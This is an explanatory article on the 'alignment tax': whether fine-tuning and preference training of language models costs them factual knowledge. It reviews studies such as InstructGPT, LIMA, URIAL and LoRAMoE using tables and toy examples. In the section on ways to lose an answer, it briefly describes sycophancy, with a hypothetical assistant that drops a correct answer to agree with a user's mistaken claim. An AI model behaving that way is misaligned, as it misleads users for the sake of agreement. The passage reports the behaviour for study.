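# Alignment tax: does making language models more conversational and helpful cost them factual knowledge?

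## How a text predictor becomes an assistant, and what "alignment tax" means

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Developers build a chat assistant in two phases. They first train the model on an enormous body of text, from which it learns grammar, facts and much else. They then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and keep to certain standards of conduct. "Alignment tax" is any loss of capability caused by this further training. Researchers disagree about whether the model loses factual knowledge, and some of that disagreement is over what "losing knowledge" means.

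### The base model

In the first phase, pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and outputs probabilities for the next token. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to give the token that actually came next a slightly higher probability. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. The model picks up facts without being given a list of them, because it predicts the word after "The capital of Australia is" better if its weights encode the answer in some form. The facts it can produce from its weights alone, without documents or search, are its parametric knowledge. A model with only this training is called a base model.

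A base model continues text. Given "What is the capital of Australia?", it may continue with "Canberra", but it may just as well continue with another quiz question or a forum user's complaint about homework posts, since web pages contain all of these. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on OpenAI's early assistant InstructGPT, points out that predicting the next token of a webpage is a different objective from following a user's instructions.

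The usual workaround is to write a prompt that makes a good answer the likely continuation. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) put 14 fictional conversations, about 4,600 words in all, before the user's message. They left unprompted models out of the comparisons judged by humans because those models would rarely have kept to the dialogue format or stopped in the right place. Researchers still use such prompts, and *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) gives its base models three worked examples before each question. Prompting a model to show what it can do is called elicitation, and a base model usually needs more of it than an assistant does.

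### Supervised fine-tuning

The second phase, post-training, usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which many papers call instruction tuning. The model trains on prompts, each paired with an example reply written by a person or another model. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), a report on a family of models whose training data and intermediate versions are all public, lists more than two million for one of the assistants.

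For each example, the training program joins prompt and reply into one sequence, with markers that show whose turn it is and a further marker where the reply ends. It runs the model over the sequence and reads off, at every position in the reply, the probability that the model gave to the token that actually stands there. The model always sees the true earlier tokens of the example, never its own guesses. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, write the loss, the number that training tries to make small, in a form equivalent to this:

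$$L(\theta) = -\sum_j m_j \log p_\theta(t_j \mid t_{<j})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $t_j$ for the token at position $j$ and $t_{<j}$ for everything before it. The switch $m_j$ is 1 for tokens of the reply and 0 for tokens of the prompt, so the model uses the prompt to predict the reply but isn't trained to predict the prompt itself. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the model should learn to produce the assistant's response, and that loss on the prompt can lead it to memorise prompts instead. Two other papers challenge this convention. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) includes the instruction tokens in the loss, and *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) gives prompt and reply adjustable weights. The usual loss is the special case where the prompt's weight is 0 and the reply's is 1.

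The program then works out in which direction a small change of each weight would lower the loss, and takes a step that way:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L(\theta)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Ouyang and colleagues made 16 passes through their examples. The model began to overfit after one pass, judging by its loss on held-out examples, but they continued because further passes raised people's ratings of its replies.

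The formula treats manner and content the same way. Suppose the invented question "Who designed the lighthouse at Port Ellery?" has the example reply "Great question! Marta Quill designed it." If each word is one token, the base model might give "Great" a probability of 0.02 as the opening word and "Marta" a probability of 0.05 after "Great question!" The first contributes $-\log 0.02 \approx 3.9$ to the loss and the second $-\log 0.05 \approx 3.0$. The training step raises the raw score of each correct token in proportion to one minus its probability, so the two get almost the same push, 0.98 and 0.95. The model becomes more likely to open cheerfully and to name Quill.

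Suppose instead that the base model had been trained on text about the lighthouse and already gave "Marta" a probability of 0.9. The name then adds only 0.1 to the loss, and the example teaches little besides the cheerful opening. The same reply can therefore teach style to one model and facts to another. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) study replies that require knowledge the base model has not firmly absorbed. They treat this mismatch as a source of hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

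### Preference optimisation, KL divergence and LoRA

Preference optimisation trains a model on judgements of which of several replies is better. In Ouyang and colleagues' version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), contractors ranked four to nine replies to each prompt. A second network, the reward model, learned to score the preferred reply $y_w$ above the rejected one $y_l$ by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(y_w) - r(y_l))$, where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ turns a difference in scores into a probability. A reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO then adjusted the assistant to produce high-scoring replies. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. Both methods learn from comparisons of whole replies, so if judges prefer a friendly wrong answer to a curt right one, training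 makes the model more likely to give the friendly wrong answer.

To keep the model from drifting too far in pursuit of reward, Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

$$D_{KL}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The divergence is zero when $P$ and $Q$ agree everywhere and grows as $P$ puts weight on outcomes that are unlikely under $Q$. If $P$ gives Quill's name 0.9 and all other answers together 0.1, while $Q$ gives 0.5 to each, the divergence is about 0.37. The reference in the InstructGPT penalty was the model after SFT. Such a penalty can keep a model close to that reference, but it does not restore anything the model lost during SFT.

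LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a way to do either kind of training while updating far fewer weights. The developer keeps the original weights fixed, adds two thin matrices beside a weight matrix $W$, and trains only those. Their product $BA$ has the same shape as $W$, and the model computes with $W + BA$. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while two thin matrices of width 16 have about 131,000 in total. Removing $BA$ restores the original model exactly, but while it is in place, the model's answers can change, including its answers about lighthouses.

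### The tax as a subtraction

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the alignment tax as a difference between two scores. In slightly simplified notation:

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{before}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{after}})$$

$\Phi$ is the score on some set of tests. A positive result is a tax, and a negative result is an alignment bonus. The result is a net figure, so a model that loses forty correct answers and gains forty others shows no tax.

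The term "alignment tax" is older than its use for benchmark scores. The earliest example in Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry comes from a 2019 talk by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky. In this earlier, wider sense, it covers extra developer time and computing power as well as lost performance, according to markovial's *Alignment Tax* entry on the Alignment Forum. Askell and colleagues brought the term into the language-model literature in 2021. They described a worry that aligned models "may be weaker than raw or unaligned models", and tested it on models they had steered with a prompt or a related form of training, not with SFT on example replies. A year later, Ouyang and colleagues used the term for InstructGPT's lower scores on some public tests.

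In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, a senior author of the InstructGPT paper, later proposed measuring the tax as the extra computation an aligned model needs, when it is used, to match its score before alignment. If the model can match that score by attempting every task twice and keeping the better result, the tax is 100%. This measure appeals to anyone selling a model by the token. For facts, it works only if the correct answer still appears in some of the attempts.

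The result depends on what counts as "before", whichever unit one picks. Ettinger and colleagues report scores for the 7- and 32-billion-weight versions of their Instruct assistants after each stage of post-training. The last stage is reinforcement learning, much of it on tasks where a program can check the answer. PopQA tests factual recall and MATH tests mathematical problem-solving.

| Assistant and test | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
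|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, PopQA | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |
| 7B, PopQA | 16.5 | 20.7 | 14.1 |
| 32B, MATH | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| 7B, MATH | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 |

Compared with the SFT model, the larger assistant scores 1.3 points higher on PopQA, while the smaller one shows an alignment tax of 2.4 points. Compared with the DPO model, both show a tax, 3.5 points for the larger and 6.6 for the smaller. These differences are too large to be chance variation between runs, since PopQA scores in the same project typically varied by less than 0.2 points.

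These figures don't include the step from base model to assistant, which is the one most people have in mind. That step would also be hard to define here, because the Olmo 3 base model had already seen instruction data late in its first phase of training, and SFT for the Instruct assistants started from a related model that had already been through SFT.

Other studies start later still. Sun and colleagues define "before" as the pretrained model but run their experiments on finished assistants. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) do so deliberately in *CapTrack*, reasoning that companies usually adapt an existing assistant rather than a base model. That is sensible to measure, but a small tax in such a study is weak evidence of what the model lost when it was first turned into an assistant. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) also requires comparing models at a fixed level of safety. Otherwise,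 a developer could report a tiny tax for a model that had hardly changed.

The choice of test matters as much as the starting point. When Wang and colleagues tuned the 13-billion-weight LLaMA model on ShareGPT, a collection of user-shared conversations, its score on the knowledge test MMLU rose from 42.3 to 49.3, but its score on TyDiQA, a set of questions in 11 languages, fell from 43.2 to 30.5. This tax had little to do with stored facts, because each TyDiQA question comes with a passage containing the answer. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) uses "alignment tax" for losses in reasoning, variety of output and calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), a single DPO recipe did not harm performance on one task, slightly reduced it on another and ruined it on a third, and none of the three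 tasks tested factual knowledge.

### Tests of knowledge, and what else can lower a score

Five tests come up again and again in this debate:

- TriviaQA consists of questions by trivia enthusiasts; without its supporting documents it is a test of closed-book question answering, meaning answers from memory alone.
- PopQA asks short questions about people, places and works that range from famous to obscure.
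- SimpleQA, from OpenAI, asks short, deliberately hard factual questions with one correct answer each, and counts declined questions separately from wrong ones.
- MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from elementary to professional level.
- TruthfulQA asks questions that invite a popular misconception, and checks whether the model repeats it.

Benchmark scores don't always measure what a model remembers. Ettinger and colleagues report a SimpleQA score of 84.7 for their larger Instruct assistant, but they list it under tool use, where the model could search the web. MMLU tests reasoning as well as facts, and picking the right answer from its four options is easier than producing it unaided.

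An assistant may also decline to answer. Ouyang and colleagues prompted their models to reply "I have no comment" when uncertain. On TruthfulQA, the InstructGPT models then tended to give true but uninformative replies, which the original GPT-3 did less well. Scoring every abstention as an error would make a model appear to have lost knowledge when it may only have become more cautious.

Weaker reasoning can also look like forgetting. Answering "How many years after the Port Ellery lighthouse did the pier open?" requires two dates and a subtraction, so a model that knows both dates can still get it wrong. Reasoning can also improve while factual recall gets worse. In the Olmo 3 figures, MATH scores rose during the final stage while PopQA scores fell. Thede and colleagues try to separate these effects by separately scoring what a model can do under ideal prompting, what it does by default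 (including whether it answers at all), and how reliably it carries out instructions. But their parametric knowledge category combines PopQA with school arithmetic and programming problems, so a change in its average doesn't necessarily mean a change in factual knowledge.

### Three ways to lose an answer

Suppose the base model reliably named Marta Quill as the designer of the Port Ellery lighthouse, but the assistant made from it gives the wrong name. The score drops by one answer, and at least three different things could have caused the error.

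The fact may be gone from the weights. The assistant then fails however it is prompted, whether with the plain question, a rewording of it, or an encyclopedia article about Port Ellery that breaks off just before Quill's name. This is the most serious kind of loss, because only new training or an outside source could restore the fact. It is also the hardest to establish, because a researcher can show only that every prompt tried so far has failed, and another might still work.

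Or the fact may still be in the model, but ordinary prompts no longer bring it out. The assistant then gets a plain question wrong but completes the encyclopedia article correctly. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives a procedure for telling the two cases apart. It puts each question to a model eight times and counts it as passed if more than half of the gradable answers are correct. A fact is *encoded* if the model passes at least one of two tasks that supply the original Wikipedia text leading up to the answer. It is *known* only if the model passes all four ordinary questions about it. If the fact is who designed a lighthouse, two of these questions ask for the designer, and two name the designer and ask for the lighthouse.

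Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95 to 98% of 2,150 facts but could not recall 25 to 33% without reasoning before answering. Even strong models, then, commonly encode facts that they cannot recall directly. But the study compared finished models with one another, so it doesn't show whether post-training makes encoded facts harder or easier to recall.

The remaining possibility is that the assistant can produce Quill's name by ordinary means but outputs something else. For example, it answers correctly when asked neutrally, but agrees with a user who adds "I'm sure it was Tom Ferrand". Researchers use the term sycophancy for agreeing with a user's stated belief even when it is wrong. Ouyang and colleagues draw a related distinction between truthfulness, whether a model's statements are true, and honesty, whether they match what the model "believes". They measured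 only truthfulness because they saw no way to determine a model's beliefs. In the lighthouse example, a partial check is to ask again without the remark about Ferrand and see whether the assistant names Quill.

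## The view that tuning damages what the model knows

Suppose again that the base model named Marta Quill as the designer of the Port Ellery lighthouse and the assistant names someone else. On this view, fine-tuning at least partly overwrote the fact. The same weights store a model's facts and determine its manner. Fine-tuning changes those weights to improve the manner, and nothing in the usual loss preserves the facts.

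### How one lesson can undo another

A language model uses the same weights to predict a lighthouse designer's name, a closing bracket and a polite greeting, so training that improves its greetings can make it worse at facts about lighthouses. This does limited harm during pretraining, because the text is varied and later passages about lighthouses correct the error. Fine-tuning data usually lacks such passages. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models learn one task after another, explains that an update which helps with a new task can disturb the internal representations that supported earlier ones. Researchers call a sharp loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting.

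A line of algebra shows when it happens. Let $L_{\text{reply}}$ be the loss on an example reply and $L_{\text{fact}}$ the loss on a fact that the fine-tuning data never mention. One small training step on the reply, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the loss on the fact by approximately

$$\Delta L_{\text{fact}} \approx -\eta \, \nabla L_{\text{fact}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{reply}}$$

The dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the results. If the reply and the fact depend on different weights, the sum is zero and the fact is unaffected. If they share weights, the loss on the fact goes down when the gradients point in the same direction and goes up when they point in opposite directions, which makes the right answer less likely.

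An invented model has three weights. Only the cheerful opening "Great" uses $a$, only Quill's name uses $b$, and both use $c$. The score for opening a reply with "Great" is $a + c$, and the score for "Marta" after "The lighthouse at Port Ellery is the work of" is $b - c$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns each score into a probability. Training then uses only replies that open with "Great", at a learning rate of 1. Each step adds $1 - p$ to both $a$ and $c$, where $p$ is the current probability of "Great".

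| Training steps | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | Probability of "Great" | Probability of "Marta" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.00 | 2.20 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 1 | −2.05 | 2.20 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.78 |
| 2 | −1.30 | 2.20 | 1.70 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 3 | −0.90 | 2.20 | 2.10 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| 4 | −0.67 | 2.20 | 2.33 | 0.84 | 0.47 |

After four steps the model usually opens cheerfully, but it gets the designer wrong more often than right, although no training example mentioned a lighthouse. If the model had stored the fact more strongly, with $b$ at 4, the probability of "Marta" would have dropped only from 0.98 to 0.84. If the name's score had been $b + c$, the same four steps would have raised its probability from 0.90 to 0.99. Interference can therefore help some facts while it harms others. A real model spreads each fact over many weights, and we can't determine from the algebra alone whether the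 typical overlap is large enough to matter.

### What InstructGPT lost

The measurements that made the alignment tax well known date from 2022. Ouyang and colleagues tested the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 before post-training, after SFT, and after the reinforcement learning stage with PPO. These are the zero-shot results, meaning that the prompt contained no worked examples:

| Test | GPT-3 | After SFT | After PPO |
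|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (accuracy) | 0.781 | 0.753 | 0.743 |
| DROP (F1) | 27.53 | 15.79 | 13.08 |
| SQuAD v2 (F1) | 64.30 | 57.67 | 43.68 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 38.92 | 36.90 | 24.16 |

F1 measures the overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer, and BLEU is a similar measure for translations. All four scores fell at both stages, and SFT alone cut the DROP score by more than 40%. The scores fell less with a variant of PPO that mixed in pretraining text.

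None of these tests measures recall of stored facts, so the original evidence for the alignment tax is poor evidence that alignment destroys knowledge. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the best ending for a description of an everyday situation. DROP and SQuAD v2 test whether it can answer questions about a supplied passage, and many DROP questions also require counting or arithmetic. The closest thing to a factual test in the same results is TruthfulQA, where the share of answers both true and informative rose from 0.251 for GPT-3 to 0.271 after SFT and 0.752 after PPO, using a question-and-answer prompt. TruthfulQA measures how well a model avoids popular misconceptions, so the rise doesn't show that the model had more facts available.

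### Base models against assistants on factual questions

He, Li and colleagues (2024) did test recall in *Chinese SimpleQA*. They wrote 3,000 short factual questions in Chinese, on subjects from engineering to Chinese culture, and compared pretrained models with versions that had gone through SFT or RLHF. Most models declined significantly, though the size of the change varied. The Baichuan2 models declined most, with F-scores dropping by 47% for the 7-billion-weight version and 28% for the 13-billion-weight version.

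Greater caution is unlikely to explain most of a 47% drop in F-score, unless the model declined mainly questions it could have answered. The F-score that He and colleagues use is $2c/(1+a)$, where $c$ is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly and $a$ is the share that it attempts. In their main results, Baichuan2-7B left 22% of the questions unattempted. If a model that had attempted every question instead declined 22% at random, its F-score would fall by about 12%. If it declined only questions that it would have got wrong, its F-score would rise. However, the comparison includes everything that each developer did after pretraining, so the loss can't be attributed to SFT in particular.

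*The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (Khalil and Mourad, October 2026) also compares models on the same prompts. Khalil and Mourad were competing to extract facts from models of up to 32 billion weights without search or further training. They tested four base models and the assistants made from them on the areas of 100 lakes and other places. The base models completed sentences such as "The total area of Vygozero is", and the assistants completed the same sentences and also answered in a chat. Khalil and Mourad sampled 8 to 12 answers for each wording and accepted any figure within 5% of the true one.

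| Model | Base | Assistant, in chat | Assistant, completing the sentence | Correct answer sampled at least once, base → chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.95 → 0.69 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.84 → 0.47 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.82 → 0.77 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.90 → 0.87 |

The first three columns of figures give the share of places for which the model's most frequent answer was right, using the wording that worked best for that model. The Gemma 3 assistants did slightly worse with the base model's prompt than in the chat format, which suggests that the chat format was not the problem. For many places, the correct area also no longer appeared in any of the assistants' answers. Khalil and Mourad conclude that the tuned model forgot facts it had learned. That goes a little too far, because assistants tend to vary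 their answers less than base models do, so a dozen samples show less of what an assistant can produce. Still, this is the best support for the view among the comparisons between finished models discussed here.

The loss also depends on the particular training. Gemma 2 27B has the same developer and size as Gemma 3 27B, but its assistant lost only 8 points, a difference that is barely distinguishable from chance with 100 questions. The gap also varied with the kind of fact. When Khalil and Mourad ran a full competition entry with each version of Gemma 3 27B, the base model beat the assistant by 0.203 on areas and by 0.156 on seating capacities, but by only 0.012 on which countries share a border. Interference would produce this pattern if the model's knowledge was strong for well-known borders and weak for exact figures, as with the two values of $b$ above.

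### What happens as the training grows

Finished assistants differ from their base models in too many ways to isolate a cause. In *LoRAMoE*, Dou, Zhou and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned copies of one base model, Llama 2 7B, on different amounts of data. Their examples covered seven kinds of task, including translation, summarisation, sentiment classification and closed-book questions. Scores on most tasks rose and then levelled off, but on closed-book questions, heavy training eventually pushed them below the starting point. The larger set in the table also includes tasks such as writing database queries.

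| Closed-book test | Base model | After 3 million examples | After 10 million examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 52.2 | 51.1 | 30.9 |
| Natural Questions | 18.5 | 24.5 | 14.2 |
| TriviaQA, filtered | 33.5 | 21.6 | 15.7 |
| Natural Questions, filtered | 7.8 | 7.3 | 5.0 |
| HotpotQA | 11.2 | 13.4 | 7.6 |

Natural Questions consists of real search queries, and HotpotQA consists of questions that require combining facts. The fine-tuning data included about 79,000 TriviaQA training questions, and earlier researchers had found that such training sets overlap with the test sets. A model can learn the overlapping answers during fine-tuning, which hides losses elsewhere. Dou and colleagues therefore also tested on questions without the overlap, and the filtered rows show those results. For TriviaQA, only 254 questions remained, and the number the model answered correctly fell from about 85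 to 55 and then to 40. The sample is small, but chance can't plausibly account for a fall of that size.

An unfamiliar format probably does not explain this result, because the model practised closed-book questions throughout its training. But very little of that training resembled the training of a chat assistant. The three million examples included 650,000 restaurant and business reviews to classify and 500,000 translations. Modern developers also use datasets of this size, such as the two million prompts for one of the Olmo 3 assistants, but with much more varied replies. This experiment therefore gives little reason to expect a 21-point fall on TriviaQA when a model is tuned on a few thousand conversations.

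In *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained models on five writing tasks in sequence: simplifying text, replying with empathy, asking questions, explaining, and writing headlines. They measured knowledge with MMLU. LLaMA-7B's score fell from 37.27 to 24.05. The score of Alpaca-7B, which is LLaMA-7B already tuned on 52,000 general instructions, fell from 39.29 to 29.88.

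Random guessing among MMLU's four options scores 25, so LLaMA-7B lost all of its advantage over guessing. The most likely reason is that it could no longer handle this kind of exam question, rather than that it had lost every relevant fact. Its score also fell from 41.36 to 27.62 on reading comprehension, where the passage supplies the facts. Luo and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that narrow training damages a model, but it doesn't isolate the effect on factual memory.

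The floor at 25 also helps explain their surprising finding that larger models forget more. BLOOMZ with 7.1 billion weights fell from 33.08 to 25.61, and the version with 1.1 billion weights fell from 27.19 to 23.84. Both ended at about the level of guessing, and the larger one lost more because it started higher, an explanation Luo and colleagues also suggest.

The Alpaca figures count against a sweeping version of the view. In these results, narrow training did more harm than broad training. Broad instruction tuning had left the model two points better on MMLU than its base version, and it seems to have protected the model during later training. Luo and colleagues also mixed 10,000 of Alpaca's general examples into LLaMA-7B's training on the five tasks. LLaMA-7B's score on the humanities part of MMLU fell from 34.72 to 30 with the general examples and to 26.8 without them.

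### Where the wrong words come from

Test scores show how many answers are wrong, but not how the errors arise. In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) examined the wrong words themselves. They tuned base models, mainly Llama 2, on public sets of 1,000 to 326,000 instructions, using either LoRA or full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights. Then, for each token in the tuned models' replies, they gave the base model the same question and the reply up to that point, and checked how likely the base model was to produce that token.

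With LoRA, the tuned and base models mostly chose the same words, differing mainly at the start of sentences and in style words such as "However" and "typically". For Llama 2 7B, the KL divergence between the two models was about 0.5 over the first 5% of each sentence and below 0.2 over the rest. With full fine-tuning, it was about 1.1 at the start and still 0.6 to 0.7 afterwards, so the tuned model was also choosing different words in the body of its sentences, where much of the factual content is.

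Many of these words came from the fine-tuning data. Four evaluators with doctorates marked phrases that were false or didn't answer the question, then searched the training examples for a source. They traced 87% of 1,000 such phrases from fully tuned models to examples about similar concepts, compared with about 14% of 500 phrases from LoRA models.

One case shows the process at a single token. Someone asks for the longest word in English, and the model has written "pneumonoultramicroscop" so far. The base model gives a 98.7% probability to "ics", which leads to the right word, *pneumonoultramicroscopicsilicovolcanoconiosis*, and less than 1% to "ic". After full fine-tuning, the probabilities are 32.4% and 46.7%, so the model writes "pneumonoultramicroscopic" and stops. The fine-tuning data contained an unrelated reply about folding paper that used the word "microscopic", which apparently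 weakened the correct association, much as "Great" weakened "Marta".

Ghosh and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo grade the replies for factuality from 1 to 5:

| Llama 2 model and tuning data | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, Alpaca, 52,000 examples | 3.42 | 2.07 |
| 7B, Tulu mix, 1,000 examples | 3.48 | 2.13 |
| 7B, Tulu mix, 326,000 examples | 3.72 | 3.35 |
| 70B, Tulu mix, 326,000 examples | 4.43 | 3.75 |

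LoRA scores higher every time, and Ghosh and colleagues conclude that full fine-tuning degrades knowledge. But they give no grades for the untuned base models, so the figures compare two ways of tuning and can't show how much knowledge was lost with either one. With the Tulu mix, more data made the fully tuned 7B model more factual, whereas Dou and colleagues found that more data eventually made results worse. Meta's own chat version of Llama 2 7B, which had been through far more post-training, scored 4.34, higher than any Llama 2 7B model that Ghosh and colleagues tuned and tested on the same questions.

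The settings may have exaggerated the gap as well. Ghosh and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00005 for both methods, and a rate that suits LoRA's small matrices can be too high for full fine-tuning, which updates every weight. This seems to have happened with Mistral 7B. After full fine-tuning on the 52,000 Alpaca examples, it scored 1.20 for factuality, 1.77 for clarity and 1.04 for helpfulness, so training had broken the model as a whole, not just its factual knowledge.

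Some of the errors Ghosh and colleagues found don't require any loss of knowledge. LIMA is a set of 1,000 long, careful replies, many of them from expert forums. A model tuned on it learned to write at length even when it lacked the facts to fill a long answer. Asked about Einstein's major works after 1915, it began sensibly and then invented papers on the quantum theory of the zinc atom and the silver atom. Ghosh and colleagues had GPT-4 shorten the LIMA replies and tuned another model on the result. In about half of the comparisons, evaluators found that the long-winded model hallucinated where the concise one didn't, though none of their five categories covered the opposite outcome. The model that invented Einstein's papers may have had just as much knowledge of Einstein as its base version, but it had copied a form of answer that required more.

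### Does a lower score mean a lost fact?

The main objection to this view is that all of these tests measure answers, and a model can retain a fact while answering badly. On DROP, for example, InstructGPT's large zero-shot loss after SFT disappeared when the prompt included worked examples, with GPT-3 scoring 35.27 and the SFT model 35.85. The PPO model still trailed at 27.78. A little training can have a similar effect. In *Beyond Math and Code* (2026), 100 training steps raised the TriviaQA score of OLMo-2-13B-Instruct from 68.62 to 81.27, and such a short run probably didn't teach the model that many new facts. Hou and colleagues likewise attribute part of the measured decline in continual fine-tuning to "spurious forgetting", a loss that later training can reverse. The three-weight model shows how this could work. The weight that belongs to Quill's name alone, $b$, stayed at 2.20, and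 bringing $c$ back down would restore the answer.

Dou and colleagues answered part of this objection by tuning a fresh Llama 2 7B solely on 250,000 closed-book questions, then testing it on questions that didn't overlap with the training set. Its scores jumped after roughly the first thousand examples and then barely changed. They infer that this practice teaches a model to deliver answers it already has. The remaining examples add little because they don't contain the answers to the test.

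They then trained another copy of the model on three million examples of other tasks, with no closed-book questions, and only afterwards gave it the closed-book practice. If the three million examples had only disrupted how the model answers, the practice should have raised its scores to those of the fresh model.

| Closed-book test | Base model | Question practice only | Other tasks, then question practice |
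|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, filtered | 33.5 | 36.2 | 13.7 |
| Natural Questions, filtered | 7.8 | 12.8 | 3.6 |
| HotpotQA | 11.2 | 16.1 | 7.1 |

On every test, the model first trained on other tasks scored less than half as high as the model trained only on questions, and well below the untuned base model. The gap also appears on HotpotQA, which has 5,622 test questions, so the small size of the filtered sets does not explain it. The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that heavy tuning changes only the format of answers.

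The experiment cannot establish that the forgetting is "irreversible", as Dou and colleagues call it. They tried one remedy on one small model, and it failed. Training on three million examples may also have made the network learn less from the same practice, regardless of which facts it still contains. They also did not try the Wikipedia prompts that Calderon and colleagues used to find facts that direct questions had missed.

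## The view that tuning changes style and leaves knowledge in place

Dou and colleagues needed millions of narrow examples to damage a model's knowledge, but developers can make a decent assistant with far fewer. On the rival view, which starts from this fact, fine-tuning has little opportunity to teach facts or disturb them because it uses only a tiny fraction as many tokens as pretraining, which covers trillions. If the assistant names the wrong designer for the Port Ellery lighthouse, then on this view it has only learned a new way of replying, and some other prompt would still get it to name Marta Quill.

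### One thousand examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) called this idea the superficial alignment hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and alignment teaches it which of the formats seen in pretraining to use with people. If that is right, a small set of examples should be enough to turn a pretrained model into an assistant.

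The LIMA training set had 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens. The researchers took 400 from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for fiction and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves. They wanted varied prompts but replies in a uniform style, so they removed Stack Exchange answers that were short, written in the first person or dependent on other answers. They then trained the 65-billion-weight LLaMA model on the set with the usual supervised fine-tuning loss and no preference optimisation.

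Crowd workers compared LIMA with other assistants on 300 new prompts. They judged its reply at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, Google's Bard's 58% of the time, and that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65% of the time. LIMA also did better than a LLaMA model of the same size trained on the 52,000 Alpaca examples. LIMA could hold a conversation even though its fine-tuning data contained none, and adding just 30 hand-written conversations made it much better at this. Thirty examples seem too few to teach a model to converse from nothing, so pretraining must have supplied most of the ability.

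The experiment is much weaker evidence about facts. The crowd workers chose the reply they preferred, which doesn't measure how many facts LIMA could recall compared with the untuned LLaMA. The hypothesis is about where knowledge comes from, so a model could learn every fact in pretraining, lose a tenth of them in fine-tuning, and still fit Zhou and colleagues' wording. Inferring "no alignment tax on knowledge" from it requires assuming that training which adds little knowledge also removes little. That assumption is plausible for 1,000 examples but less obvious for the two million used to train one of the Olmo 3 assistants.

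### Which words change

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence in a tuned model's replies to 1,000 instructions. The model wrote each reply by always choosing its most probable next token. At every position, the researchers gave the base model the same instruction and the reply so far, then checked where the tuned model's next token ranked among the base model's predictions.

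The chat version of Llama 2 7B chose the base model's top-ranked token at 77.7% of positions and one of its top three at 92.2%. Two other pairs of models gave similar results. Most of the tokens outside the top three were stylistic, such as "Thank" at the start of a reply, "However", "sorry", the number that opens a list, or the "Remember" that introduces closing advice. In a reply about a dog breed, the word "Chihuahua" and the animal's weight and length were all the base model's first choice. The base and chat models differed most at the start of a reply and agreed more as it went on.

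If tuning mostly changes a model's style, a prompt might produce the same change. Lin and colleagues wrote a prompt called URIAL, which contains general instructions and three fixed examples in the style of an assistant, and used it without changing the base models' weights. With this prompt, the base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B matched or beat the tuned versions on ratings of factuality, helpfulness and clarity.

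URIAL is good evidence that base models can already do much of what people want from an assistant. The token counts are weaker evidence that facts survive tuning, because facts take up so few tokens. A reply of 100 tokens may contain a single name, and getting it wrong changes perhaps two of them. The second may not even count as a change. If the assistant writes "Tom Ferrand" where the base model ranked "Marta" first, the base model's next prediction has to follow "Tom", and "Ferrand" could easily be its top-ranked token too.

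The middle category is also too broad. In Ghosh and colleagues' example of the longest word in English, the base model gave the wrong token a probability of less than 1%, but that token could easily have been its second or third choice. Lin and colleagues' method would then have counted it in the 92.2%. The method also starts from what the tuned model wrote, so it can't detect a fact that the base model would have mentioned and the tuned model left out.

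### The trouble with judging by preference

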